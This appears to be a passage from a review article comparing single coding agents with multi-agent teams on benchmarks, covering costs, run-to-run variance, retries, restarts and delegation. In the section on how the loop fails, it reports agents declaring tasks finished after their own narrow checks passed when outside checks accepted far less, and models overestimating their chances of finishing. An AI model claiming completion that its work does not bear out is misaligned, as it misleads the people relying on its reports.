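Some of Co-Coder's advantage does not come from dividing work. On four of the ten DevEval projects, one of which has only one file, it put everything in a single group. It was still more than a fifth cheaper than the single agent on these four, and about a sixth faster. Chance may account for part of this, since times varied a lot between runs, but other parts of the system, such as its repair procedure, may also be better than what the single agent had.

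The gain in tests passed on DevEval is also narrow, with about three-quarters of it coming from two projects. On hone, Co-Coder passed 6 of 7 tests and the single agent averaged 2.3. On TextCNN, Co-Coder passed 5 of 10 and the single agent averaged 1.7. DevEval's projects are small, from 62 to 403 lines, and some have very few tests. The gain on CodeProjectEval is more widespread, covering 16 of the 18 projects. One of the other two is the largest, the web framework Flask, which has about 9,300 lines and on which none of the four arrangements passed any tests.

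Co-Coder's developers report that projects with more dependencies per file gained more from it, with a correlation of 0.65 across those 16 projects. But they measured the gain as the number of additional tests passed, and the projects have between 23 and 375 tests each. When the gain is measured as a share of each project's tests, the correlation is about −0.1. This drop is largely due to one project with three files and one dependency, and without that project the correlation is about 0.4. These results are therefore only weak evidence for the reasonable idea that careful grouping matters most in tightly connected programs.

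A bigger reservation is that the benchmarks supply much of the design. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues built CodeProjectEval by working backward from finished programs (*Towards Realistic Project-Level Code Generation via Multi-Agent Collaboration and Semantic Architecture Modeling*, 2025). They ran a tool on the original code to draw diagrams of its classes, and wrote documents listing its files and summarizing the classes and functions in each. Co-Coder's blueprint therefore mostly reorganizes a description of a design that human programmers had already made to work. DevEval supplies similar documents, and *Prompting Large Language Models to Tackle the Full Software Development Lifecycle* (2024), which introduced it, treats drawing up a design as a separate task. An agent that starts from a general request has to invent the files and interfaces first, and a mistake there would affect the coupling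 estimates, the groups and the order of work.

The single agent was also weak. It used GPT-5 mini, a small model, and passed only a fifth of the tests on CodeProjectEval, so a team had plenty of room to improve on it. Stronger models leave less room for improvement. With Claude Opus 4.8 on NL2Repo-Bench, Xue and colleagues measured an average score of 0.65 for one agent and 0.66 for a team of three organized like CAID.

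### Starting before the other files exist

The 17-minute limit for the calculator assumes that no agent can start the evaluator until the parser is finished. An agent can start earlier if it knows which functions the parser will provide and how to call them. In Xue and colleagues' AECP system, each agent declares the names, parameters and results of the functions it will write. The harness turns this declaration into a stub, a placeholder file with the right function names but no working code, so other agents can write code that calls those functions before they are finished.

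If every calculator file could start immediately, one agent could write the parser and evaluator in 12 minutes while another wrote the remaining three files in 10. The score would be 12 + 3 = 15 instead of 20. But an agent can't fully test its code against a stub, and the declaration may turn out to be wrong. In AECP's runs with Claude Opus 4.6 on NL2Repo-Bench, the harness found code that didn't match its declaration in 54% of tasks. In 62% of tasks, an agent revised an interface that others were already using. AECP rejects mismatched code and prevents the affected agents from finishing until they have read the revised interface.

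*CodeTeam* (2026) describes a more cautious design. It also declares every interface first and gives each file one owner, but work on a file starts only after the files it imports have been written. This is somewhat slower, but it lets agents work from real code.

Agents writing separate parts of a program usually need more than a list of function names and parameters. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *The Specification Gap*, had two agents write alternate functions of the same Python class without communicating, then joined the results. The joined classes passed 58% of the tests when the agents had full descriptions and examples, but only 25% when they had just names and parameters. A single agent passed 89% and 56%, respectively.

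This experiment deliberately made coordination difficult. One agent on the team had instructions to store data as lists and the other as dictionaries, and only the single agent could see the code that set up the shared data. The size of the gap therefore does not predict how far ordinary teams would fall behind. The experiment does show why splitting a class between agents works badly, since the functions in a class all work on the same data. Fuller descriptions raised the team's score by 33 points but left it about 30 points behind the single agent.

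Some dependencies don't appear in any declaration. *When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) gave a team an eight-step calculation with one step per agent. The team failed in all ten runs because its members never agreed whether to round the number at each step or only at the end, although they discussed it every time. No agent was responsible for the rounding rule because it didn't belong to any single step. Co-Coder's coupling estimate would miss this kind of dependency, because a plain number passed from one step to the next has no distinctive type to count. A lead dividing such work has to write the rule into every assignment or assign the affected steps to one agent.

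### How many agents?

An agent without its own share of the work can still add to the cost. In another of Destefanis and Aste's experiments, eight agents had to build a function from a specification in four parts, which left four agents without a part. Those four sent 62% of all the messages because they had to ask the others for everything. Geng and Neubig found that CAID did better on Commit0 with four engineers than with two or eight. On PaperBench, using more than two engineers increased time and cost but barely raised the score.

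The dependency network can help set the number of agents for each task. Xue and colleagues let a lead agent running Claude Opus 4.8 group the interdependent parts of each NL2Repo-Bench library into clusters and assign one agent to each cluster. It chose one agent for 39 of the 104 libraries, two for 17, three for 45, and more than three for 3. Compared with always using three agents, this cut the average time from 786 to 639 seconds and left the average score at 0.66.

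Most of the saving came from the 39 libraries with a single agent, which included all 26 that the benchmark classes as easy. Their average time fell from 749 to 403 seconds, and their score stayed at 0.82. For the 45 libraries where the lead chose three agents, both arrangements used the same number of agents, but their times still differed by 2%, which gives some idea of the chance variation.

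## How far does one agent get by testing and retrying?

A single agent is the cheaper alternative that any team has to beat, and it has been improving quickly.

### Current scores

Lyu and colleagues ran single agents on randomly drawn tasks and let each one work until it declared the task complete.

| Model and tasks | Hidden tests passed | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 30 ProgramBench tasks | 76.2% | 39 min | $5.69 |
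| GPT-6 Sol, same tasks | 69.5% | 18 min | $1.77 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, same tasks | 79.5% | 61 min | $5.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 30 NL2Repo-Bench tasks | 67.7% | 27 min | $3.02 |

The costs all use GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, so they compare how many tokens the models used. GPT-6 Sol scored lower than its predecessor but stopped in less than half the time. On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, the three models passed 56.4%, 55.5% and 73.5% of the tests. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 passed 90.7% on ten random ProgramBench tasks and 94.4% on ten from NL2Repo-Bench, with one run per task. Those samples are smaller, so they don't show how far Opus 5.5 is ahead of the GPT models.

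The share of tests passed is a generous measure. LoopsBench counts a task as solved only if every test passes at the end. The best result Li and colleagues report is 25% of 112 tasks, by Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. In July, Snorkel AI (2026) reported a three-way tie for first place on Senior SWE-Bench, another coding benchmark. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 34.7% of tasks in one attempt. Both results predate the newest models.

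### Why running the code helps

A model that rereads its own code relies on the same knowledge it used to write it. If the code contains a wrong assumption about how a sequence file can end, the model will probably make the same assumption when it rereads the code. Running `count` and getting the wrong number gives the model new evidence that something is wrong.

Two papers from 2023 studied retrying on much smaller tasks. In Reflexion, a method by Shinn and colleagues, an agent that fails writes a note about what went wrong and reads it before the next attempt. The agent needs some signal, such as a failed test, to know that it has failed. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Jie Huang and colleagues asked models to review their own answers to reasoning questions without such a signal, and the answers did not reliably improve.

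Retrying was not always worth the money, even with test results. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) had Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 debug their own solutions to short programming problems. Once they counted the cost of the repairs, the gains were often modest and sometimes disappeared. They were much larger when a stronger model wrote the feedback on the faulty code, and GPT-4 also did better with feedback from people. This suggests that the models had more trouble finding the errors than fixing them.

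Models have become much better at this since then, and they now run their own tests dozens of times unprompted in a single task. But an agent still gains little from judging its own work. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempt 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, summarize each attempt and start again with the summary, without telling it whether the first attempt had passed. Its average score rose only from 69.9% to 70.9%. When each new attempt could read summaries of four earlier attempts, chosen at random, the score rose to 75.1%.

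### Spending more on one run

The simplest way to spend more on one agent is to let it work longer. Raising its step limit does nothing if the agent stops before reaching it, which may be why Geng and Neubig saw so little change when they doubled their single agent's limit. A harness can instead tell the agent to continue each time it stops. On atlas, a ProgramBench task that rebuilds a database schema tool, Opus 5.5 stopped after an hour with 81.7% of the hidden tests passing. When Lyu and colleagues made it continue to the four-hour mark, it reached 91.1%. Codex and Claude Code both have a goal mode for this. In Claude Code, the user sets a condition, and the harness checks after every turn whether it has been met.

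Letting the model think longer at each step is less dependable. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of the runs where they compared settings. They tested models from 2025 or earlier, though, and many of the tasks did not involve programming.

In a long run, the harness repeatedly replaces the conversation with a summary. Codex does this by default when the context is 90% full. In LoopsBench, Li and colleagues estimate that an average run in Codex's goal mode used about 33 contexts. Each summary can lose something. If it leaves out why the file reader ignores a blank last line, the agent may later "simplify" that code and bring back the old mistake.

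In a restart, the harness discards the conversation and starts a new one with the saved files and perhaps notes from the previous session. Like a subagent, the new session starts with a clean context, but it has to work out from the files what is finished. The Ralph loop, which the programmer Geoffrey Huntley described in 2025, repeatedly restarts an agent on whatever work remains.

Restarts helped in LoopsBench. When an agent stopped, the evaluation software could start a fresh session on the same files to work on the unfinished requirements. This raised solved tasks from 19 to 28 for Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, and from 16 to 24 for GPT-5.5 in Codex. Li and colleagues give token counts only for the runs with restarts, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the fresh start and how much from the additional work.

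Restarting does not guarantee a good result. A separate run of the Ralph loop with Opus 4.7 solved 7.8% of 102 tasks, while the same model in Claude Code solved 17.0% of the full set without restarts. Li and colleagues did not design these runs as a controlled comparison, and other differences in the setup may explain the gap.

### Several attempts and one choice

An agent can also make several attempts at the whole task. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

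1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.3 and the agent makes k = 4 independent attempts, all four fail with probability 0.7⁴ = 0.24, so at least one succeeds 76% of the time. But the user needs one program, and picking one of the four at random succeeds only 30% of the time, the same as making a single attempt at a quarter of the price.

The 76% is also too high, because attempts by the same model tend to fail on the same tasks. Suppose the model succeeds 60% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half. The average is still 30%, but four attempts produce at least one success on only 49% of tasks. If the model always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest, extra attempts don't raise the success rate.

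In real results, repeated attempts at the same task often succeed or fail together. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 70.9% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified when Kim and colleagues ran it 16 times on each. If every attempt had an independent 70.9% chance, all 16 would succeed on about two tasks, but they did so on 209. In LoopsBench, Opus 4.7 solved 25.0% of tasks in one trial with restarts and 26.8% at least once in three trials. Independent trials with a 25% chance would have given 58%. The LoopsBench figures deserve some caution because the two additional trials added exactly two solved tasks for each of nine models and one for each of the other three, which is more regular than one would expect from chance.

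Kim and colleagues tried to get more out of repeated attempts by choosing carefully and then reusing what the attempts had found. Their method has four steps:

1. The agent makes 16 independent attempts, and the model writes a short summary of each.
2. The model compares the summaries in pairs, with eight votes per pair, until four attempts remain.
3. The agent makes 16 new attempts from scratch, each with those four summaries to read.
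4. A second tournament picks one of the new attempts.

They tested the method on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent carries out on a command line.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, one attempt | After the full method | Terminal-Bench, one attempt | After the full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.9% | 77.6% | 47.0% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 76.6% | 52.5% | 64.8% |
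| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.4% | 75.6% | 40.6% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5 | 61.4% | 69.8% | 31.3% | 38.6% |

These gains take 32 attempts and 216 votes per task. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.5 needed 14 steps per attempt in the second round, compared with 41 in the first. Most of the benefit comes from tasks that the model could already solve some of the time. When all four chosen attempts had passed, 99.2% of Opus 4.5's new attempts passed. When none of the four had passed, which happened on 81 tasks, 0.1% of its new attempts passed. The method did occasionally solve a task on which all of the first 16 attempts had failed.

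With fewer attempts, the gains are smaller. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on two open models, describes a similar tournament among three attempts, which added 1.1, 2.4 and 1.9 percentage points on three versions of SWE-bench. The choice among attempts is often close to random. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) tested an existing method in which a model writes grading criteria for each task and scores the attempts against them. Two or more attempts tied for the highest score on 57% of tasks when one model produced the attempts, and on 89% when another did. Ties do no harm when all the tied attempts are correct, but otherwise the scores give no basis for choosing between them.

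### How the loop fails

The most common failure on hard building tasks may be stopping too early. Lyu and colleagues read all 17 single-agent runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on seven hard ProgramBench tasks, and in every one the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed. On skeema, a database tool, the agent's tests never connected to a database. On gittype, a typing game, the agent merged error messages with ordinary output before comparing its program with the reference, so it couldn't notice when a message went to the wrong place. An agent's claim that it has finished is therefore weak evidence that it has. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a set of trials in which a model submitted work every time, but an outside check accepted only 44% of it.

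But an agent that is made to continue can keep reworking the same small part of the program. Lyu and colleagues let GPT-6.1 Sol work for many hours on delta, a tool for displaying the differences between files, and then had it resume the same conversation. It spent the next hour checking only syntax highlighting, the one open item in its notes. Six hours later, its program passed the same tests as before. New sessions that started from the same code checked other features, and within half an hour their programs passed 10 to 20 more tests.

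An agent can also break parts that already work. Lyu and colleagues identified the causes of 27 such breaks in long single-agent runs. In 15 of them, the agent had edited code that every input passes through, usually to add an error check, and the new code rejected valid input for another feature. In the DNA tool, a stricter file reader written for `sample` could break `count` this way. Rerunning the old `count` tests would reveal the problem only if they included the kind of file that the new check rejects.

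LoopsBench measures how often this happens. Repeated checks on previously passed tests found a new failure 7.1% of the time in Claude Code and 4.8% in Codex. The rate was only 0.2% in mini-SWE-agent, a much simpler harness, mostly because its agents had finished little that they could break. Li and colleagues attribute the new failures partly to a lack of tests. Agents wrote an average of 28 tests per task in Claude Code and 24 in Codex, compared with 44 in the original projects. The agents also received no running score, so some of the failures may be due more to missing feedback than to carelessness.

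Agents also keep working on tasks they will not finish. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can recognize such tasks. They first let five models work without a spending limit and recorded every step. Then they replayed each recording up to a given step and asked the same model how many more tokens or other resources it would need. The model had to give a range or declare the task impossible. The tasks came from SWE-bench, a box-pushing puzzle, a search exercise and a simulated warehouse.

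All five models' predictions were too optimistic on all four kinds of task. In runs that eventually failed, the models predicted more than 70% of the time that they could finish, even after using 60% of the budget. Their predictions became much more pessimistic only in the last fifth of the run. The models that solved the most tasks were not necessarily the best at predicting. On SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 71.9% of its tasks, but only 30.3% of the ranges it predicted for the remaining cost contained the true value.

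Late warnings can still save tokens. Stopping each run the first time the model declared the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model. The share of successful runs would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. The token savings don't subtract the tokens needed to question the model at every step. They also average over all four kinds of task, and only 64 runs per model involved programming, so the figures for coding agents could be quite different.

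## Does a team write better programs than one agent for the same time or money?

A team of agents loses most of its advantage over a single agent when both spend the same amount. In ten comparisons that independent testers published in autumn 2026, the team scored higher in eight, by less than five percentage points in all but one of those. The team cost 1.4 to 5.1 times as much as the single agent across the ten. These comparisons support a weaker claim than the one OpenAI makes to developers, which is that several agents bring both faster completion and "higher intelligence" on complex tasks that divide well.

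### Sixty random tasks

Lyu and colleagues drew 30 tasks at random from NL2Repo-Bench and 30 from ProgramBench, ten from each of three difficulty levels. They had Codex do each task in two ways, as a single agent given only the task and as a team. In the team runs, the prompt also allowed the lead agent to delegate independent parts "when useful". The lead decided how to divide the work and how many subagents to start, up to 20 at once. Each run continued until it finished on its own or reached four hours.

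The lead agent did not have to delegate, but with GPT-5.6 Sol it did so in every team run, typically using 7 to 10 subagents.

| Model and tasks | One agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, NL2Repo-Bench | 67.7% in 27 min, $3.02 | 70.6% in 19 min, $11.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ProgramBench | 76.2% in 39 min, $5.69 | 77.4% in 40 min, $18.32 |
| GPT-6 Sol, ProgramBench | 69.5% in 18 min, $1.77 | 71.0% in 24 min, $5.52 |
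| GPT-6.1 Sol, ProgramBench | 79.5% in 61 min, $5.50 | 84.2% in 52 min, $14.30 |

The team scored 1.2 to 4.7 points higher than one agent and cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. These costs all use GPT-5.6 Sol prices. *GPT-6 Sol vs Claude Opus 5.5* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol launched at half those prices, so bills for GPT-6 Sol would be about half as large, but the team would still cost about three times as much as one agent.

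Switching to a newer model helped more than adding subagents. One GPT-6.1 Sol agent scored two points higher than the GPT-5.6 Sol team and cost less than a third as much at the same prices, though it took about 20 minutes longer.

More than half of the 4.7-point gain with GPT-6.1 Sol comes from one program, hush. The single agent passed 13.0% of its tests and the team passed 87.7%, which adds 2.5 points to the average over 30 tasks. On quinn, a networking library, the team passed only 68.4%, compared with 96.7% for the single agent. One of the team's subagents had added a module that made every client call wait 30 seconds. Without these two programs, the average gain is about 3.5 points. The median gain is 1.5 points.

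The GPT-5.6 Sol runs on ProgramBench are a poor test of dividing a program among agents, because the lead agents hardly divided it. They started 331 subagents across the 30 tasks, and only two of these wrote any of the program's code. The rest explored how the reference program behaved, so in nearly every team the lead wrote the program alone while about ten subagents did research for it. GPT-6.1 Sol's leads used between two and seven subagents per task and gave them parts of the program to write. On the 15 tasks for which Lyu and colleagues list the subagents' work, 47 of 49 subagents wrote code for the program. GPT-6.1 Sol's 4.7-point gain is therefore the more relevant figure for a team that splits up the writing, though it comes from one run per task.

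### Equal time and equal money

A team spends money much faster than one agent. On NL2Repo-Bench, the single GPT-5.6 Sol agent spent about 11 cents a minute on average, and the team spent about 60. At those rates, three dollars paid for nearly all of the single agent's run but only about five minutes of the team's.

| GPT-5.6 Sol's score | NL2Repo-Bench, one agent | NL2Repo-Bench, team | ProgramBench, one agent | ProgramBench, team |
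|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 minutes | 16.9% | 47.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| After 20 minutes | 64.6% | 70.1% | 69.4% | 68.9% |
| After $3 | 67.1% | 31.5% | 67.6% | 0.0% |
| At the end | 67.7% | 70.6% | 76.2% | 77.4% |

On NL2Repo-Bench, the team did much better than the single agent after five minutes, but much worse after each had spent three dollars. A user would therefore prefer the team when in a hurry and the single agent when on a small budget.

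The early lead depends on how the benchmark tests the program. NL2Repo-Bench's tests import a library and call its functions, so each part can pass tests before the rest is written. If the DNA tool were a library, the tests for `reverse` would pass once `reverse` and the file reader worked, even if no agent had started on `sample`. Several subagents writing different parts at once can pass many of these tests quickly.

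ProgramBench's tests run the whole program from the command line, so none can pass until the program builds and has a main file that connects its parts. The team's lead wrote that file after a median of 11.6 minutes, compared with 9.0 minutes for the single agent. At its average rate of spending, the team used up three dollars in less than seven minutes, which explains its score of zero at that budget.

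With the newer models, one agent also did better than a team on a budget of three dollars. On ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol scored 67.9% alone and 39.9% with a team, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 76.0% alone and 1.0% with a team. The results at equal time were less consistent. After 20 minutes, the team scored almost three points lower than one agent with GPT-6 Sol, but almost five points higher with GPT-6.1 Sol.

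With GPT-5.6 Sol on ProgramBench, a single agent did better than the team at every budget up to about $23, roughly four times the single agent's average cost. At the higher budgets, the single agent usually stopped long before spending the whole budget, and one that kept working until it had might do better.

### Cheaper subagents

Lyu and colleagues repeated the GPT-5.6 Sol comparison with a team whose lead ran on Sol and whose subagents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, which costs about a twentieth as much per token. The team still cost more than one Sol agent and scored lower on both benchmarks. On NL2Repo-Bench, it scored 65.3% at a cost of $5.12, against 67.7% and $3.02 for the single agent. On ProgramBench, it scored 74.0% at a cost of $6.08, against 76.2% and $5.69. It was faster only on ProgramBench, where it finished in 28 minutes instead of 39.

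On NL2Repo-Bench, the Luna subagents accounted for 3% of the team's cost, or about 15 cents per task. The lead agent alone cost 1.6 times as much as a single agent doing the entire task, so the team would have been more expensive even if Luna had been free. Delegating evidently didn't reduce the lead's work. It still had to write the assignments, read the reports and put everything together, and it may also have had to repair weaker code, though the cost figures don't show how much of its time went to each.

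The Luna subagents also ran at a lower reasoning setting than the Sol subagents, so the test combines the effects of a smaller model and less thinking. The team with Luna subagents lost 2.4 points on NL2Repo-Bench, but the 95% interval runs from −5.5 to +0.4, so it may not write worse programs. It almost certainly costs more on that benchmark, with an interval of 1.5 to 1.9 times the cost of a single agent.

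### How much of the gain is chance?

The same agent can get different scores on the same task. When Lyu and colleagues ran the single GPT-5.6 Sol agent twice on each ProgramBench task, the two scores differed by 7.1 points on average. The median difference was 2.6 points, so most pairs were close and a few were far apart. Teams varied by a similar amount, 6.5 points on average.

The gain from a team is smaller than the variation between runs, so one run on one task is almost no evidence of its size or direction. Repeating the whole comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol reversed the sign of the gain on 10 of the 30 tasks. On quinn, the team gained 1.0 point the first time and 28.4 the second. On ripsecrets, it gained 2.6 points and then lost 15.7.

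Averaging over 30 tasks cancels part of the noise. In the first comparison, the team came out 3.1 points ahead of the single agent at 2.0 times the cost. In the second, shown in the table above, it came out 1.2 points ahead at 3.2 times the cost. The cost ratio was lower in the first comparison partly because many subagents ran at a low reasoning setting. Across both comparisons, the team came out 2.2 points ahead at 2.6 times the cost, and did better on 22 tasks and worse on 8.

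A single bad run can still move an average of 30 tasks. In the second comparison, the single agent passed 85.0% of the tests for errcheck and the team passed 35.0%. Leaving out errcheck raises the team's average gain from 1.2 points to 3.0. Based on the spread of gains across the 30 tasks, the 95% interval for the 1.2-point gain is about −3 to +6. Lyu and colleagues give a similar interval, −3.3 to +8.4, for the 2.9-point gain on NL2Repo-Bench. Both intervals include zero, so either gain could be due to chance.

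The evidence that teams help at all is stronger than these intervals suggest, because the wins are spread over many tasks. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the team did better than the single agent on 22 of the 29 tasks with published scores for both, tied on three and did worse on four. If the two were equally good, a split this uneven would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand. But most of the wins are small, and the average depends heavily on a few tasks.

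Much of the gain comes from hard ProgramBench tasks, probably in part because a single agent stops working on them before it has checked enough. The median gain on the ten hard tasks was 2.0 points with GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.6 with GPT-6 Sol and 8.4 with GPT-6.1 Sol. On the twenty easier tasks, it was 1.7, 0.6 and 1.0 respectively. On NL2Repo-Bench, the median gain was smaller on hard tasks (1.1 points) than on the others (3.3). Samway and colleagues, who built their own kind of team, found the largest gains on ProgramBench's easy tasks.

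### The same test with Opus 5.5

Lyu and colleagues also ran a smaller version of the test with Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, using ten of the random tasks from each benchmark and one run per setup. On ProgramBench, the team averaged 95.5% and the single agent 90.7%, but the team cost 3.1 times as much. Almost all the gain came from three programs: the file-comparison tool delta, the compiler solar, and lightningcss, which shrinks web style sheets.

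| ProgramBench task | One agent | Team | Subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| delta | 63.4%, $55 | 80.7%, $289 | 6 |
| solar | 72.9%, $41 | 85.5%, $107 | 12 |
| lightningcss | 76.6%, $53 | 95.2%, $216 | 13 |
| jsonschema | 99.2%, $32 | 99.6%, $55 | 4 |
| Average of the other six | 99%, $12 | 99%, $18 | 0 to 2 |

Opus 5.5 mostly did the easier tasks without delegating, which limited the extra cost. Delegating them could hardly have improved its results, since one agent already passed 99% of the tests.

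The gains on the three hard programs are larger than the usual variation between runs, but later runs on two of them, delta and solar, were less favorable to the team. Lyu and colleagues gave a single Opus 5.5 agent four hours and a team two hours, and ran three such pairs on each program. After two hours, the team was ahead in all six pairs, by 0.5 to 21.4 points. After four hours, the single agent had roughly caught up with the team's two-hour scores, averaging 66.5% on delta against the team's 70.5%, and 71.4% on solar against 69.6%. The team spent money about 1.8 times as fast during the first two hours, so if the single agent kept spending at the same rate, the two cost nearly the same in total. On these programs, the team got similar results in half the time for little extra money, but it didn't clearly produce a better program for the money.

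On NL2Repo-Bench, the Opus 5.5 team scored 90.5%, lower than the single agent's 94.4%, and cost 1.4 times as much. The whole deficit comes from one task, python-pathspec, whose hidden tests use helper functions from a file that the benchmark doesn't supply. The single agent wrote every helper the tests needed, but the team's lead left out two, which lowered the team's score on that task to 54.6%. On the other nine tasks, the team averaged 94.5% and the single agent 94.0%.

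Teams with cheaper Haiku 4.5 subagents had mixed results. On NL2Repo-Bench, they scored 88.0%, or 93.4% without python-pathspec, slightly below the single agent in both cases. On nine of the ten ProgramBench tasks, they averaged 95.6%, about the same as the all-Opus team and three points above the single agent. However, the lead chose Opus for many of the subagents on the hard programs, including 17 of 32 on delta. On the tenth task, lightningcss, the team spent $160 and left no program that could be built.

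### Fifty web applications

In *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), the testing company Vals AI compared teams with single agents on work that seems easier to divide. Its Vibe Code Bench (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) requires an agent to build a complete web application from a written specification. Another AI agent then opens the application in a browser and tries about ten tasks that a user would perform. A web application divides naturally into parts such as the database, the server and the screens, but these have to work together for a test to pass.

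Vals AI had GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each build 50 applications, alone and in teams, at medium and maximum reasoning effort. It told each team's lead agent to split the work into independent parts, delegate each one, and then combine and check the results, whereas Lyu and colleagues had only allowed delegation. The lead could run up to five subagents at once. Each setup built each application once.

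| Model and effort | One agent | Team | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% in 12 min, $1.22 | 84.9% in 12 min, $3.07 | +7.3 (+2.3 to +12.4) |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% in 38 min, $4.82 | 90.4% in 28 min, $8.54 | +1.4 (−1.7 to +4.5) |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% in 20 min, $4.08 | 91.2% in 27 min, $9.10 | −0.3 (−3.2 to +2.5) |
| Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% in 75 min, $23.77 | 93.2% in 174 min, $122 | +3.4 (−1.4 to +8.3) |

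Only GPT-6 Sol's gain at medium effort is statistically clear. Vals AI compared the team and the single agent on each of 50 applications and tested whether the average difference could be due to chance. A gain as large as 7.3 points would arise by chance in about one in 200 such tests, or about 2% after correcting for the four comparisons. The other three gains are compatible with no effect, although the interval for Opus 5.5 at maximum effort is wide enough to include a fairly large effect.

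GPT-6 Sol's medium-effort team is the strongest evidence in either study for teams at equal time, since it scored seven points higher than one agent in the same 12 minutes. The evidence is weaker at equal cost, because a user can also spend more on one agent by raising its reasoning effort. That took GPT-6 Sol from 77.6% for $1.22 to 89.0% for $4.82. The team scored 84.9% for $3.07, and a straight line between the two single-agent results gives about 83.5% at that cost. Vals AI didn't test an effort level in between, so it's unclear whether one agent would match the team for the same money, and it would probably take longer.

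For Opus 5.5, neither a team nor more effort made a clear difference. Its teams were also slower than its single agents, and the maximum-effort team was by far the most expensive setup. Most of the extra money went on resending the subagents' conversations, even though providers charge much less for text they have already processed. The maximum-effort team's subagents read a median of 224 million such tokens per application, compared with 55 million for the single agent. At the $0.40 per million tokens that Lyu and colleagues use for Opus 5.5, 224 million tokens cost about $90, most of the team's average cost of $122.

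As in the tests by Lyu and colleagues, the choice of model could matter more than the choice between one agent and a team. A single Opus 5.5 agent at medium effort scored 91.5% in 20 minutes for $4.08. GPT-6 Sol's maximum-effort team scored 90.4% in 28 minutes and cost more than twice as much. *Agenten-Teams* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that Vals AI ran the two models in different harnesses, which may account for some of the difference.

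## Where does a team's gain come from, and can one agent get it alone?

Teams gained most on ProgramBench's hard tasks, so Lyu and colleagues looked there for the reason. A team usually checks more of the program before it stops, each of its subagents starts with an empty conversation, and its finished code tends to have more files. Lyu and colleagues gave a single agent the first two advantages, one at a time, and measured whether its score rose. They didn't experiment with the number of files, so they could only observe which runs had more files and how those runs scored.

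### One sentence instead of a team

The first experiment used 16 of the benchmark's 18 hard tasks, and each run ended on its own or after four hours. On atlas, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 47% of the hidden tests for $2.20, and a team passed 77% for $31. Lyu and colleagues then gave the single agent an extra instruction, which they call the probe sentence. It tells the agent to try each of the reference program's commands, options and input formats before writing any code, and to record the exact output. The agent must then check its own program against these records. With the probe sentence, one agent passed 75% for $3.80.

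In the DNA tool, an agent might test its own `sample` command by picking two sequences from a file of three. To probe the original, it would also request five sequences from that file. The original might print all three, report an error or pick some twice, and the agent can't find out which by testing its own code.

GPT-5.6 Sol's subagents mostly did this kind of probing, as they did on the random tasks. The leads started 151 subagents on atlas and four other hard tasks, and none of them wrote a line that remained in a finished program. Samway and colleagues found something similar in their system, where workers that only explored and planned raised the score as much as workers that also wrote and checked code.

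| Model | One agent's score | Team's gain (added cost) | Probe sentence's gain (added cost) | Comparisons with the reference program: one agent / team / probe sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | +8.8 points (+275%) | +6.7 points (+50%) | 15.3 / 17 / 23.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | +6.0 points (+291%) | +0.8 points (+5%) | 7 / 26 / 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | +2.8 points (+176%) | −1.5 points (−9%) | 19 / 56 / 10 |

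The scores are averages over the tasks. The last column gives the median number of commands that ran both programs on the same input.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the probe sentence produced about three-quarters of the team's average gain at a fraction of the extra cost. Most of the sentence's gain came from four programs (atlas, broot, gittype and skeema), where it and the team both added about 21 points. On the other eleven tasks with scores for both, the sentence added 1.4 points and the team 4.2, though much of that difference comes from one bad run on the program gomplate.

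On gittype, both teams passed between 56 and 75 tests that a single agent failed because it put error messages in the wrong place, a mistake the single agents' checks couldn't detect.

*SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. One agent only probes the reference program and writes a description of it under headings such as flags, error patterns and edge cases. A second agent then starts with an empty conversation, reads the description and writes the program. With GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort, this raised the average score from 59.0% to 65.1%, and from 30.8% to 40.0% on the 29 tasks the paper counts as hard. Three weaker models gained 2.7 to 7.2 points.

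The method combines probing with a fresh start, and it more than doubled GPT-5.5's cost, from $2.54 to $5.85 per task. Chen and colleagues argue that a larger budget alone would not have helped the ordinary agent, because it always stopped by choice. However, an agent that stops by choice may improve if the harness makes it continue, as Opus 5.5 did on atlas. The paper's results support probing first, but they don't separate its effect from the effects of a second session and more spending.

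### Why passing tests mean so little

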